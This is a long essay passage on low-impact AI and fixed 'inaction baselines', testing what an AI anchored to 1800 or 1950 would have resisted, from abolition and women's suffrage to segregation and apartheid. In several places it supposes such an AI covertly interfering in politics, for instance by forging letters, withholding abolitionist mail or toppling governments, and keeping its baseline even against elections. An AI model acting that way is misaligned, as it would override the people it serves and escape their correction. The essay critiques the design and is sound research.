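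Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go furthest in the other direction. They object that older impact measures take the agent's perspective, and they derive a measure of human power from stated principles. It counts how much power each person has, regardless of who they are, and treats moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one as an improvement. In a simple case, where each goal is either certain or impossible and one parameter is set to 1, each person adds 1 divided by the number of goals they can attain to a total that the AI tries to make small. On the estate, emancipation reduces the total from about 4.6 to 1.2, and the owner's loss of two goals hardly affects it. But this AI is no longer an anchored optimizer, because it pursues a better distribution of power instead of staying near a baseline. Heitzig and Potham start from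 a moral duty to empower people, especially those with little power.

### How much detail

The builders also need to decide how finely to describe the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the problem that every action has a physical impact, since it rearranges particles and the differences spread. They want the machine to have no *important* impact, so they group together worlds that match on a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list might have billions of entries. The individual entries don't have to matter to anyone, as long as an AI could not take over the world without disturbing many of them.

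A list like this works as a tripwire with the inaction baseline that Armstrong and Levinstein use. With a fixed baseline of 1800, nearly everything that people did in the nineteenth century would trigger it. Vaccination changes death rates, and railways change prices, travel times and the noise level in thousands of towns. By 1860, the US population had grown by 4.9 times its 1800 size. If the machine measures both population and slavery as multiples of their 1800 levels, sixty years of births and immigration are a larger departure than the end of slavery. A machine with this measure would oppose abolition along with most of the century's other changes.

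Coarser descriptions avoid this problem but miss other changes. If the builders record harvests, exports and rents, and the same people pick the same cotton for wages after emancipation, the description may barely change. National totals can also completely hide a reform in one state. The U.S. Census Bureau's *number of slaves in the territory enumerated 1790 to 1850* (1909) puts the enslaved population of New York at 20,903 in 1800 and 4 in 1840. Over the same forty years, the national number rose from about 894,000 to nearly 2.5 million. A machine that tracked only the national number would correctly record a large expansion of slavery but miss its near-disappearance from New York.

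Choosing the middle level of detail requires knowing which differences matter. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that in a billion years the planets are in different places. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact has to draw on what people care about.

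### What the penalty weight can and cannot fix

The penalty weight β is meaningful only relative to the units of distance. If the builders express the enslaved share of the population as 0.168 instead of 16.8 percentage points, they need a β a hundred times larger to get the same behavior.

Suppose again that a machine loses 20 points for stopping a political change, and compare that loss with one year's penalty for the change. If distance is measured in percentage points of population share and β is 2, the penalty is about 34 points for abolition and about 9 for slavery's growth to its 1860 level, so the machine stops abolition and allows the growth. If distance is measured by headcount and β is 10, the penalty is 10 points for abolition and 34 for the growth, so the machine allows abolition and stops the growth. Builders who wanted abolition could add a reward of 25 points a year for a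 world without slavery, which would outweigh the abolition penalty under the headcount measure but not under the population-share measure.

Raising or lowering β moves the cutoff but doesn't change how changes rank by distance. Under the share measure, a β below about 1.2 allows both the growth of slavery and its abolition, and one above about 4.7 stops both. No value stops the growth while allowing abolition. The cutoff also favors small reforms over large ones, regardless of merit. Ending slavery in New York in 1800 would have moved the national share by only 0.4 points, and β would have to exceed 50 before stopping it was worth 20 points to the machine. Reformers who went state by state might achieve a lot before any single step was large enough for the machine to resist.

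Armstrong and Levinstein cap the task reward but not the penalty, so that an AI can never justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain. The cap is a sensible protection against a badly written goal, but it makes large reforms harder still, because beyond a certain distance no improvement, however good, can outweigh the penalty.

### Would a better measure have spared abolition?

Defenders of anchoring can reply that this is a reason to choose the measure well. One good candidate is the losses-only measure that counts all ten people on the estate. It gives emancipation a penalty of 0.2 and re-enslavement a penalty of 5.4, and its formula has no term for slavery.

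But the builders had to decide to count the enslaved people, give each of them the same weight as the owner, and put wages and marriage on the list of goals. If they had counted only the owner, the penalty for emancipation would have been ten times larger. The list is also easy to distort. An owner could insist that selling a field hand is hundreds of separate goals, one for each combination of field hand and possible buyer. If emancipation then removed 200 of the owner's options instead of 2, the losses-only penalty would be 20, well above the 5.4 for re-enslavement. The formula has no rule for deciding when two goals are the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by importance and learning the weights from human feedback, but builders in 1800 would have to decide whose feedback to collect.

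Naiff and Goel offer the defenders a more promising argument, that people agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland has a large impact. Where people disagree, the machine can cautiously treat an act as impactful if it is impactful to any human. The claim about agreement seems right, and it would probably have held in 1800, when a planter and the people he enslaved could all have agreed that abolition would be an enormous change. But that agreement puts abolition far from the baseline. The cautious rule would penalize both abolition and the enslavement of free people, without distinguishing between them.

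Naiff and Goel also argue that overestimating impact is the safer error, since it only makes the machine less useful. That is true if the penalty covers only what the machine does. With a fixed baseline, a machine that overestimates the impact of other people's reforms has more reason to stop them.

Another option is to penalize harm instead of change. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the usual formula but penalizes the rate at which an action does harm compared with a reference action. Amodei and colleagues made a similar suggestion ten years earlier, calling side effects a stand-in for harm to others and observing that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. But not everyone liked abolition, since slaveholders lost property that the law recognized. A builder who penalizes harm has to decide whether that loss is a harm, and whether keeping people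 enslaved is one.

The judgment a builder needs may still be much smaller than a complete moral theory. "Count every person's options equally, and don't penalize gains" is one sentence, and someone could accept it without having thought about slavery at all. That is an advantage over writing down everything people value. But builders could not have derived this rule from the conditions of 1800, when the law counted people very unequally. They would have had to supply it themselves, even though the anchor was meant to let them avoid relying on moral principles that their contemporaries disputed.

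The choice of weights matters less when the danger is extinction. An AI that killed everyone would change population, harvests, prices and nearly anything else on a long list of features, so builders who disagreed about every weight could still agree on a measure that penalized it heavily. Abolition changes some features a great deal and others hardly at all, so its distance from 1800 depends heavily on the weights.

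## Slavery and its abolition under an anchor set in 1800

Suppose the builders have agreed on how to measure change from a fixed baseline of 1800. Their AI tracks who is enslaved and who is free in each place, and it can interfere in politics without losing much of its other work. What it would defend still varies from one colony to the next, because the law of slavery in 1800 differed from place to place and parts of it were already changing.

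### Slavery in 1800, place by place

By 1800, several northern US states had begun to end slavery. Vermont's constitution of 1777 banned it for adults, Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, and Massachusetts courts had turned against slavery by 1783. New York copied Pennsylvania in 1799. Its act, reproduced in The Free Womb Project's *New York, 1799*, made children born to enslaved mothers after July 4, 1799 legally free but required them to work for the mother's owner until age 28, if male, or 25, if female. Everyone born earlier stayed enslaved. The New York State Archives' *An Act for the gradual abolition of slavery* explains the long service as a way to appease owners. An owner could also give up a child to the local overseers of the poor at age one, then collect public money for boarding the same child.

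New Jersey did not begin to abolish slavery until 1804. Its law, printed in Rutgers University's *An act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, set shorter terms of service, ending at age 25 for men and 21 for women. Slavery was legal everywhere south of Pennsylvania.

In 1800, British merchants could still legally buy and sell captives, and they carried more people from Africa than the traders of any other country. The historian Seymour Drescher, in *The Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and the British Intercolonial Slave Trade*, puts the enslaved population of the British Caribbean that year at about 765,000, including islands that Britain had recently captured.

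The status of slavery was most confused in the French colonies. In 1791, enslaved people revolted in Saint-Domingue, then the richest plantation colony in the Americas. A French commissioner, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, declared them free in 1793, and the colony sent three delegates to Paris to defend the decision, one of them a former slave. Portail Esclavage Réunion, a website on the history of slavery in Réunion, describes how the National Convention heard them on February 4, 1794, and voted to abolish slavery throughout French territory. According to Éduscol, the French education ministry's site for teachers, the decree took effect in practice only in Saint-Domingue, Guadeloupe and Guiana. Britain occupied Martinique, Saint Lucia and Tobago and kept slavery there, while planters in the Indian Ocean colonies blocked the decree.

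| Place | Position in 1800 | Later change | Machine fixed on 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Slavery legal, but children born since July 1799 free after long service | 1817 act to end slavery by 1827 | Resists |
| New Jersey | Slavery legal | 1804 act for gradual emancipation | Resists |
| British Caribbean | Slavery and slave trade legal | Acts of 1807 and 1833 | Resists |
| Southern United States | Slavery legal | Thirteenth Amendment, 1865 | Resists |
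| Guadeloupe | Slavery abolished since 1794 | Restoration of slavery, 1802 | Resists |
| Martinique | Slavery legal under British occupation | French law of 1802 keeping it | Does nothing |

### What the machine would have resisted

The common criticism that an AI anchored on the world of 1800 would have blocked moral progress is correct for the largest cases. Such an AI would have resisted Parliament's 1807 act ending the British slave trade and its 1833 act, which freed nearly 800,000 people in the colonies after forced "apprenticeship" that lasted until 1838. It would also have resisted the Thirteenth Amendment, which completed the freeing of about four million Americans.

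An AI anchored in 1800 would also have resisted Napoleon's restoration of slavery. Napoleon took power at the end of 1799 and at first had no intention of undoing the abolition of 1794, as he said publicly several times (Fondation Napoléon, *Le rétablissement de l’esclavage par Napoléon*, 2020). But the colonists had received no compensation for the people freed by abolition (Goncharova, *The Counter-Revolution of 1802 in the French Colonies*), and in 1802 a peace treaty with Britain gave France back the islands where slavery had never stopped.

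Accounts differ on how far the law of May 20, 1802, reached. *Reinstatement of slavery by Napoleon* says the law kept slavery in Martinique, Tobago and Saint Lucia, while separate decrees in July and December restored it in Guadeloupe and Guiana. The Napoleon Series' *Law for Re-establishing Slavery in the French Colonies* describes the May law as a first step toward recovering Saint-Domingue, but says it had the opposite effect. The people of Saint-Domingue defeated the French army and founded Haiti in 1804. Slavery in Guadeloupe lasted until 1848.

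An AI anchored in 1800 would have spared Guadeloupe those 46 years of slavery and opposed the invasion of Saint-Domingue. Defenders of anchoring can fairly count this in its favor, but the benefit is rather accidental. The AI would have defended freedom in Guadeloupe and slavery in nearby Martinique because the British had held Martinique but not Guadeloupe. With an anchor date of 1790, it would have defended slavery on both islands.

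The defender has a larger example in the American interior. David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery, writes in The New York Review of Books that owners and traders moved some 900,000 enslaved people from the eastern seaboard to the old Southwest in fifty years. Most of that land had few or no slaves in 1800, so a machine that counted enslaved people place by place would have had a reason to stop the migration. People in Virginia would have stayed enslaved, but fewer would have had their children sold to Mississippi.

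### Keeping the level or continuing the trend

So far the machine has treated 1800 as a set of fixed facts. But the New York act was less than a year old when 1800 began, and almost all of its effects were still to come, so it is unclear what keeping New York as it was would mean.

An AI anchored on New York in 1800 could treat the state's 1799 gradual abolition act in three ways. If it keeps the number of enslaved people constant, it has to defeat the act, because no one will be born into slavery to replace those who die. If it keeps the law constant, it has to let the act run, and slavery disappears very slowly, with the last people born before July 1799 dying in bondage as late as the 1880s. If it continues the direction of the law, it might accept the further act of 1817, under which, according to New York State Archives' *An Act relative to slaves and servants*, all slaves were to be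 free by 1827, although children born after 1817 could still owe service until they were 21.

In the British Caribbean, by contrast, deaths among enslaved people outnumbered births, so the enslaved population stayed level only as long as ships kept bringing captives. As Drescher recounts, George Canning told the House of Commons in 1802 that Jamaica had imported nearly 700,000 Africans over a century to reach an enslaved population of 250,000. Once the trade stopped, the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from about 765,000 in 1800 to 685,000 in 1830. An AI built to hold that population at its 1800 level would therefore have had to keep the slave trade going.

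Canning was discussing Trinidad, which Britain had captured in 1797. It had about ten thousand enslaved people and almost as much unused land fit for sugar as Jamaica. He and the abolitionist William Wilberforce both feared that planters would bring in up to a million more Africans to work that land. An AI built to continue this trend of expansion would have helped the planters, while one built to hold slavery at its existing level would have kept the number of enslaved people in Trinidad at about ten thousand.

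The actual outcome was closer to the second, because the British government restricted the movement of slaves to its new colonies in 1805 and Parliament banned the Atlantic trade two years later. From 1808 to 1833, Trinidad and Demerara together received well under a thousand enslaved people a year, while Cuba imported seventeen times as many.

In New York, extending the trend works better than holding slavery at its 1800 level, but in Trinidad it works far worse. The AI's builders would also have to choose which figures to extend and how far back to start. New York had about 21,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly the same number in 1800, so a line through those two counts is almost flat, even though the legislature had already voted to end slavery. In Guadeloupe, the trend from 1790 to 1800 was toward freedom, but France restored slavery there in 1802.

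### Would slavery have ended anyway?

What an AI would have had to do to block abolition depends on why abolition succeeded, which historians have argued about since 1944. If slavery was failing economically, the AI would have had to prop up an industry on three continents for decades. If abolition depended on a few dozen people and a lucky run of events, a forged letter or a canceled loan might have been enough.

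#### The economic account

That year Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, published *Capitalism and Slavery*. He argued that profits from slavery had helped pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution, and that the West Indian colonies then went into permanent decline after the American war of independence. In his account, the colonies had poor soil and indebted planters, protective tariffs led them to grow more sugar than the British market could absorb, and an industrial economy no longer needed them. Williams acknowledged the abolitionists' skill at propaganda but held that "overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition" of the slave trade, and that overproduction in 1833 did the same for slavery itself.

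Drescher replied to Williams in the 1977 book *Econocide*, which used the same kind of evidence, overseas trade figures, to argue that abolition was economic suicide. The value of West Indian exports to Britain rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The islands' share of all British trade peaked in the early 1800s and began its long decline only well after Parliament had banned the slave trade.

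The economic historian David Eltis estimated that Britain spent about £12 million between 1816 and 1865 on suppressing other countries' slave trading, in addition to the £20 million it paid to slave owners. Slave prices in the Americas kept rising throughout this period, which is hard to explain if planters were losing interest in slaves.

Davis found Drescher's case convincing overall, but noted that neither Drescher nor his supporters had explained why many people at the time believed the islands were in decline. Ryden (2003), in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, offers an explanation. Both sides had used London sugar prices, which included the cost of wartime shipping and were raised by inflation. Ryden instead used prices from Jamaican records and corrected them for inflation. These prices fell over the eighteenth century, and fell steeply after a brief rise during the Haitian Revolution, so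 many planters faced a financial crisis just before 1807.

This is good evidence that planters were in trouble, and it may help explain why Parliament could defeat them over the slave trade. It is weaker evidence that slavery was dying out, because prices also fall when planters produce too much sugar, and a glut can pass. When the economic historian Barbara Solow defended Williams, Davis replied that a mountain of evidence had undermined the idea of irreversible decline.

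Williams's critics have not ruled out that money played a part. A contributor to The New York Review of Books (1995) pointed out that people may have voted for abolition believing, even if mistakenly, that it would cost them nothing. If they did vote on a mistaken belief, the machine might have been able to stop the bill of 1807 without bribing or deceiving anyone, by giving members of Parliament a correct forecast of what abolition would cost.

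#### Brown's argument from contingency

Why did Britain turn against slavery if it was still profitable? Christopher Leslie Brown, a Columbia University historian who wrote *Moral Capital* (2006), starts by distinguishing disapproval of slavery from action against it. Many eighteenth-century Britons thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he explains that the American Revolution changed this by splitting the political elite. American patriots blamed British slave merchants, the British blamed American planters, and both sides could use the issue against their opponents. Quakers, evangelicals and others then found that opposing slavery also served their own causes. The abolition movement started in the 1780s, when the slave trade was near its height.

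In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown called the changes of the nineteenth century "very unlikely" given the state of the world in the eighteenth. He knew of no case in the Americas in which slaveholders had given up slavery because it no longer paid, and he saw no reason why slavery could not have continued into the twentieth century. Machines might have replaced field hands, but owners had always also used enslaved people as servants, soldiers and clerks, and exploited them sexually. Brown added that nobody can prove or disprove any of this. But in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he claims only that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was not inevitable.

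Brown thinks the most improbable step was the rise of a movement against slavery at all. Once it existed, he thinks, some kind of legislation against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely, because every generation would fight over the question again. The London committee against the slave trade first met in 1787, so a machine anchored and switched on in 1800 would have come thirteen years too late to prevent the movement from starting, and an anchor set in 1780 would have been more dangerous to abolition.

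The abolition movement was also very large. Davis reports Drescher's finding that about two thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed a petition against the slave trade in December 1787. In 1833, nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, including 187,000 women whose names filled a single roll almost half a mile long. Signatures for immediate emancipation outnumbered those against it by more than 250 to one. Brown partly explains this support by noting that opposing slavery required very little sacrifice from the signers, since most of the consequences were overseas.

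Parliament was much easier to influence than a million and a half petitioners. In 1796 a bill to end the slave trade failed in the Commons by 74 votes to 70, so a handful of members could decide the matter. By 1807 the vote was 283 to 16, and a machine with a fixed baseline would have needed a different method, such as bringing down the government that supported the bill. The machine might not have been able to stop abolition for good, but it would have gained something from every year of delay.

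#### MacAskill's use of the history

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) made this debate familiar to people who think about lock-in. MacAskill accepts Brown's case and treats the late eighteenth century as a time when values could have developed in several ways before becoming hard to change. Part of his evidence is that antislavery movements did not arise independently in many countries. Jacques Pierre Brissot, for instance, founded the main French antislavery society after visiting abolitionists in London.

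MacAskill also cites the historian Michael Taylor, who argues that the 1833 act could easily have come decades later. It followed a reform of Parliament in 1832 and a large slave rebellion in Jamaica, and without them the campaign might have stalled. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, one of the campaign's leaders, would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years, but the law passed nine years later. An AI with an inaction baseline could hardly have predicted the date better than Buxton did.

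Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Brown stresses the contingency of the historical moment, while MacAskill stresses the contingency of the activists' choices. An AI could more easily have blocked abolition if it depended on those choices, because stopping a few people is easier than undoing the American Revolution. But Brown doubts that any one person was indispensable. He thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Thomas Clarkson, whom he regards as the most important English abolitionist, had died of smallpox at six.

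Crooked Timber's essay *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits abolition to people who changed moral opinion and passes over revolution, war and the payments to slave owners. This seems right, and it affects the thought experiment because quiet interference in London would have had no effect on the army of former slaves in Saint-Domingue. Haiti also counts against Brown's statement that no country abolished slavery without British example or force.

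The American case is more mixed, because emancipation there came through a war that political argument helped to cause. An essay in The New York Review of Books reports that many historians now agree the Civil War would not have happened without a strong abolitionist movement in Britain and America. If so, the AI's best chance of preventing emancipation in 1865 would have been in the 1830s, when the American movement was small and widely hated.

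On this evidence, slavery was not about to collapse on its own in 1800, and a capable machine could probably have kept it legal for decades longer in much of the Americas. In Britain, keeping slavery legal would have taken hard and repeated effort. The economic account would be more comforting if it were true, because slavery would then have become unprofitable and the machine would eventually have failed to preserve it.

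### American devices for keeping slavery legal

Nobody built an anchored optimizer in 1800, but Americans who wanted to protect slavery wrote rules to stop reformers from interfering with it.

Article I of the U.S. Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V prevented anyone from amending that clause before then. The states could still ban the trade themselves, and by 1798 all of them had. South Carolina reopened its ports to the trade at the end of 1803, and traders brought in roughly 40,000 Africans before 1808. Congress passed its ban in March 1807, to take effect on January 1, 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

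The clause lasted exactly as long as the framers intended, but it protected a procedure that allowed the slave trade to grow as well as shrink. An AI anchored to 1800, when no state admitted slaves from abroad, would have opposed South Carolina's decision to admit them, and on this one point it would have done better than the Constitution.

The gag rule restricted debate about slavery without changing the law. In May 1836, after abolitionists had sent Congress a great many petitions, the House of Representatives resolved to set aside every petition about slavery without printing it or sending it to a committee. The House renewed the rule in later sessions, and in 1840 it stopped accepting such petitions.

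The rule backfired. Hundreds of thousands of people signed new petitions, and John Quincy Adams, a former president then serving in the House, spent years finding ways around it. Even Northerners who cared little about slavery valued their own right to petition. In December 1844 the House repealed the rule by 108 votes to 80.

A machine might have learned from this to interfere secretly. Southern postmasters had already found a quieter method in 1835, when they began holding back abolitionist mail and the postmaster general let them. The mail-sorting machine described earlier could have held back abolitionist mail throughout the country, and the senders might have concluded that nobody was interested.

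The Corwin Amendment was a last attempt to stop southern states from leaving the Union. It would have forbidden any future amendment that gave Congress power to abolish slavery in a state. The House passed it in February 1861 by 133 votes to 65, and the Senate followed in March by 24 to 12. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making such a guarantee "express, and irrevocable". Seven states had already seceded, and the offer did not bring them back. The war began in April, and only a few states ever ratified the amendment. The Thirteenth Amendment, adopted in 1865, abolished slavery instead.

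The Corwin Amendment might not have lasted even if the states had ratified it. Its wording did not forbid its own repeal, so a later majority could have repealed it and then abolished slavery. More importantly, judges and officials would have had to enforce it, and a government at war with the slaveholders would have had little reason to.

The gag rule also depended on people, and it ended when enough members changed their votes. An anchored optimizer would not need a majority to keep enforcing its baseline. Even if reformers won every election, the enforcement would continue unless they also had the power to change the optimizer.

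The three American devices blocked moves against slavery but did not block its expansion. According to Drescher, the states and territories that were importing slaves from the rest of the country held 204,500 enslaved people in 1810 and, with Arkansas and Florida added, 697,000 in 1830. A machine that kept to the conditions of 1800 would have resisted that growth. The slaveholders who wrote and defended these rules would not have wanted such a machine, and if they had commissioned one, they would probably have asked for a different measure of distance from those conditions.

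## Women's suffrage and legal segregation under anchors set in 1800 and 1950

Almost no women could vote in 1800, so a machine with a baseline fixed in that year would have resisted women's suffrage in nearly every country that later adopted it. New Jersey was an exception, because women with property voted there until 1807. A baseline fixed in 1950 would have had more mixed results, because by then women could vote in Britain and the United States but not in Swiss national elections, and some American states required racial segregation while others prohibited it. As with abolition, a machine with an inaction baseline would have had no reason to oppose reforms that people won without its help.

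### Votes for women

New Jersey's 1776 constitution gave the vote to all inhabitants who met age, property and residency requirements, as the Library of Congress explains. In 1790 the legislature wrote "he or she" into the election law, and according to the Museum of the American Revolution's *How Did the Vote Expand?*, no other state did anything similar. A married woman's property generally belonged to her husband, so most of these voters were probably widows and single women. In *Discovering America's First Women Voters, 1800-1807*, the museum reports finding 163 women on nine poll lists.

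The New Jersey legislature ended women's suffrage in 1807 by restricting the vote to free white men who paid taxes. *Women's Suffrage in New Jersey 1776-1807* (Curry-Ledbetter, 2020) describes suffrage in the state as a political weapon. Politicians who extend a right to win elections can easily withdraw it for the same reason. An AI anchored on 1800 would have resisted the withdrawal, and it would also have defended the free Black men who lost the vote in New Jersey under the same law, in Tennessee in 1834, in North Carolina in 1835 and in Pennsylvania in 1838.

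Nearly every other change in women's voting rights moved the world away from 1800. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Britain gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification in 1918, and to all women on the same terms as men in 1928. In the United States, the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the same voting rights as men in 1920, at least in law. Swiss women gained the vote in national elections in 1971.

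| Place | Women's vote in 1800 | Later change | Machine fixed on 1800 | Machine fixed on 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Women with enough property | Lost in 1807, regained by all women in 1920 | Resists both changes | Protects the vote |
| New Zealand | No elections | Won in 1893 | Resists | Protects the vote |
| Britain | None | Won in 1918 and 1928 | Resists | Protects the vote |
| Switzerland | None | Won in 1971 | Resists | Resists |

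The mail-sorting machine described earlier could have delayed women's suffrage by holding back one letter. In August 1920 the Nineteenth Amendment needed one more state to ratify it, and the Tennessee House was almost evenly divided. Harry Burn, a 24-year-old member who had sided with the opponents, changed his vote after receiving a letter from his mother. But the delay might have been short, because Connecticut ratified the amendment the following month.

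The same machine anchored in 1950 would have defended British and American women's right to vote against anyone who tried to take it away. It would also have resisted giving the vote to women in Greece, who gained it for national elections in 1952, and in Mexico and Egypt, who gained it in 1953 and 1956. The only reason for the difference would have been that reformers in those countries won later.

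### What opponents said in Parliament

Members of the House of Commons argued about women's votes for half a century before 1918, and Hansard, the official record of debates, contains their speeches. Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, searched 6.8 million speeches from 1803 to 2005 for terms such as "votes for women" and found 6,531 that might be relevant. They then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify each one as for, against, mixed or irrelevant, with up to five speeches on either side as context.

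To check the model, two researchers labeled 300 of the speeches by hand. They agreed on 79% and settled the rest by discussion. The model matched the final labels 83% of the time.

Of the 2,942 relevant speeches, 74% supported women's political rights and 19% opposed them. Support grew from 53% of speeches in 1870–1899 to 64% in 1900–1918 and 92% after 1950. In a separate classification, 54% of the opposing speeches and 21% of the supporting ones were labeled as having sexist content. Both figures are probably too low, because the model missed about half of the cases the researchers had marked.

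Several opponents quoted in the study appealed to the existing order, though the study did not count how often opponents did this. In 1873 Earl Percy told the House that man was "ordained to rule over the woman" and called this an eternal decree. Beresford Hope argued in 1872 that the qualities that made women the comfort of the home made them unfit for politics. Sir B. Simeon predicted in 1897 that if women ever got into Parliament, "the end of this country would not be far off". In 1920, during a debate on extending the vote to younger women, a Mr. Hopkins called the measure premature and wanted a considerable interval first.

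Percy mistook a familiar arrangement for a permanent one. Simeon's argument is closer to the case for anchoring, since it treats a large step into unfamiliar conditions as a risk of disaster. Simeon's prediction was wrong, and by 1897 there was already some evidence against it, because women in New Zealand had voted in the 1893 general election without ruining the country. An AI that kept the whole world near 1800 would have prevented New Zealand's experiment too, so the British would have had less reason to doubt Simeon.

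A defender of anchoring can reply that Parliament could have repealed votes for women, whereas the anchor is meant for a strong optimizer, whose changes might be hard to undo. But that difference justifies limits only on the AI's actions, not on Parliament's.

Khursheed and colleagues find it paradoxical that suffrage took decades when so many speeches supported it, and suggest that its opponents had disproportionate influence. This is less paradoxical than it seems, because the 74% includes speeches made long after women had the vote. Before 1919, about 60% of the relevant speeches were in favor. Supportive speeches also didn't guarantee votes, and the government controlled most of the time that a bill needed. H. H. Asquith, who in 1899 said it would be "intolerable to have women sitting in this House", was prime minister from 1908 to 1916. An AI opposed to suffrage might have delayed it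 more by helping Asquith fill the Commons' time with other business than by trying to persuade its members.

### American segregation in 1950

In 1950, American segregation law varied by state, so an AI anchored to that year would have had no single rule to preserve. Arthur Sutherland, a Harvard law professor, reports in *Segregation by Race in Public Schools* that 17 states and the District of Columbia required separate schools for Black and white children just before the Supreme Court ruled on the issue in 1954. Four more states allowed separate schools, and the other 27 either prohibited segregation in public schools or had no law about it.

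The laws on restaurants, hotels, trains and theaters varied similarly. A committee appointed by President Harry Truman reported in *To Secure These Rights* (1947) that 20 states required segregation in some form, 18 banned discrimination in public places and 10 had no law either way. Eleven states required separate seating on buses, and 14 required it on trains. *States' Laws on Race and Color*, by the lawyer Pauli Murray, collects the state laws in force in 1950 and the ordinances of 24 major cities.

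A machine anchored to each state's laws would have defended segregation in Mississippi and the ban on discrimination in New York. But practice often differed from the law. Truman's committee heard that a Black visitor could hardly find a meal or a hotel room in the center of most northern cities, even where the law guaranteed service. When campaigners in Cincinnati tried to have such a law enforced, many restaurants closed for repairs. If the builders had instead anchored the machine to records of who actually ate in restaurants, it would have had a reason to help the restaurants evade the law.

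The month of the anchor date also matters. On June 5, 1950, the Supreme Court ruled that the separate law school Texas had provided for Black students was not equal to the white one. The same day, it ruled against the University of Oklahoma, which had admitted a Black graduate student named McLaurin but made him sit in a reserved row in class and at separate tables in the library and cafeteria. Moving a machine's anchor from January to December 1950 would have changed it from trying to keep McLaurin in his row to defending his right to sit elsewhere.

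Builders who wanted an AI to continue the trend of 1950 would have had to decide what that trend was. The Supreme Court had become stricter about equality since 1938, which could be read as a trend toward integration. Southern states responded, as Sutherland describes, with a large program to improve Black schools in order to keep them separate. An AI could have extended that trend to a future in which Black and white schools were equally good but still segregated.

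#### The reforms after 1950

An AI anchored to the law of 1950 would have resisted *Brown v. Board of Education*, the unanimous Supreme Court ruling of May 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. It would also have resisted the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination in employment and in places such as restaurants and hotels, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which suspended literacy tests in much of the South and let the federal government send officials to register voters.

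An AI anchored in 1950 would have had powerful allies against *Brown*, because southern governors, legislatures and school boards resisted the decision for years. Ten years after the ruling, only about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. An AI that measured attendance instead of law would have detected almost no change from *Brown* until the federal government began to enforce it seriously.

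### South Africa in 1950

In South Africa, the National Party won the 1948 election on a promise of apartheid, or legally enforced racial separation. Two of apartheid's main statutes became law in July 1950. The Population Registration Act assigned every person to a racial group, and the Group Areas Act let the government reserve each part of a town for one group. Another act that year extended a ban on sex between white and Black people to cover sex between white people and anyone who wasn't white. The Suppression of Communism Act defined communism so broadly that the government could use the act against much of the opposition to apartheid.

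A machine anchored to January 1, 1950, would have resisted all four acts. One anchored to December 31 would have defended them and opposed Parliament's repeal of the Population Registration Act and the Group Areas Act in 1991. No machine anchored in 1950 would have accepted majority rule, because the great majority of Black South Africans could not vote at any time that year.

A late anchor could still have been less harmful, depending on how the machine measured deviation. Officials needed years to apply the Group Areas Act, and they moved more than 60,000 people out of District Six, a mixed neighborhood in Cape Town, only after 1966. A machine that recorded where people lived in December 1950 would have opposed those removals, but one that recorded the text of the statutes would not have. In the Cape, men whom the government classified as Coloured, meaning of mixed ancestry, were still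 on the same electoral roll as white voters in 1950. The government removed them in 1956, which a machine that tracked the rolls would have resisted.

### Following the majority

Builders in 1950 could have tried to avoid these problems by telling the machine to accept any reform that most people approved of. A machine could also learn its values from old books, as language models trained only on text from before a chosen date do, but opinion polls record more directly what Americans thought.

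The longest series concerns schools. The National Opinion Research Center asked white respondents whether white and "Negro" students should go to "the same schools or separate schools". *American Attitudes toward Race Relations* (Smith and Sheatsley, 1984) reports that 30% nationally chose the same schools in 1942, but only 2% did in the South. The national figure reached 49% in 1956 and 90% in 1984.

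When Gallup described the *Brown* decision to Americans of all races in May 1954, 55% approved and 40% disapproved, according to its *Race and Education 50 Years After Brown v. Board of Education* (2004). But in May 1959, 53% said the decision had caused a lot more trouble than it was worth.

| Subject of the question | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Same schools for both races (white respondents) | 30% in 1942, 49% in 1956 | 90% in 1984 |
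| Approval of the *Brown* decision | 55% in 1954 | 87% in 1994 |
| Approval of the ruling against segregated buses | 60% in 1957 | 66% four years later |
| Approval of marriage between Black and white people | 4% in 1958 | 94% in 2021 |

A machine that followed the national majority would therefore have accepted *Brown* in 1954, although that majority was narrow. It would also have accepted the Supreme Court's 1956 ruling against segregated buses in Alabama. But Gallup found that approval of the bus ruling was 70% outside the South and 27% in the South. A machine built to follow the majority in each region would have kept buses segregated where the law had segregated them.

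In 1959, Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by about two to one in a national referendum in which women could not vote. They accepted it by about the same margin in 1971. An AI that followed the majority of voters would have excluded the women whose rights were at issue.

#### Protests that most people disliked

Polls showed much less support for the civil rights movement's methods than for its aims. In 1961 groups of Black and white passengers, the Freedom Riders, traveled together through the South to test court rulings against segregation on interstate buses and in bus stations. According to records at the Roper Center, an archive of opinion polls, Gallup asked that May and June, "Do you approve or disapprove of what the 'Freedom Riders' are doing?" Only 22% approved and 61% disapproved.

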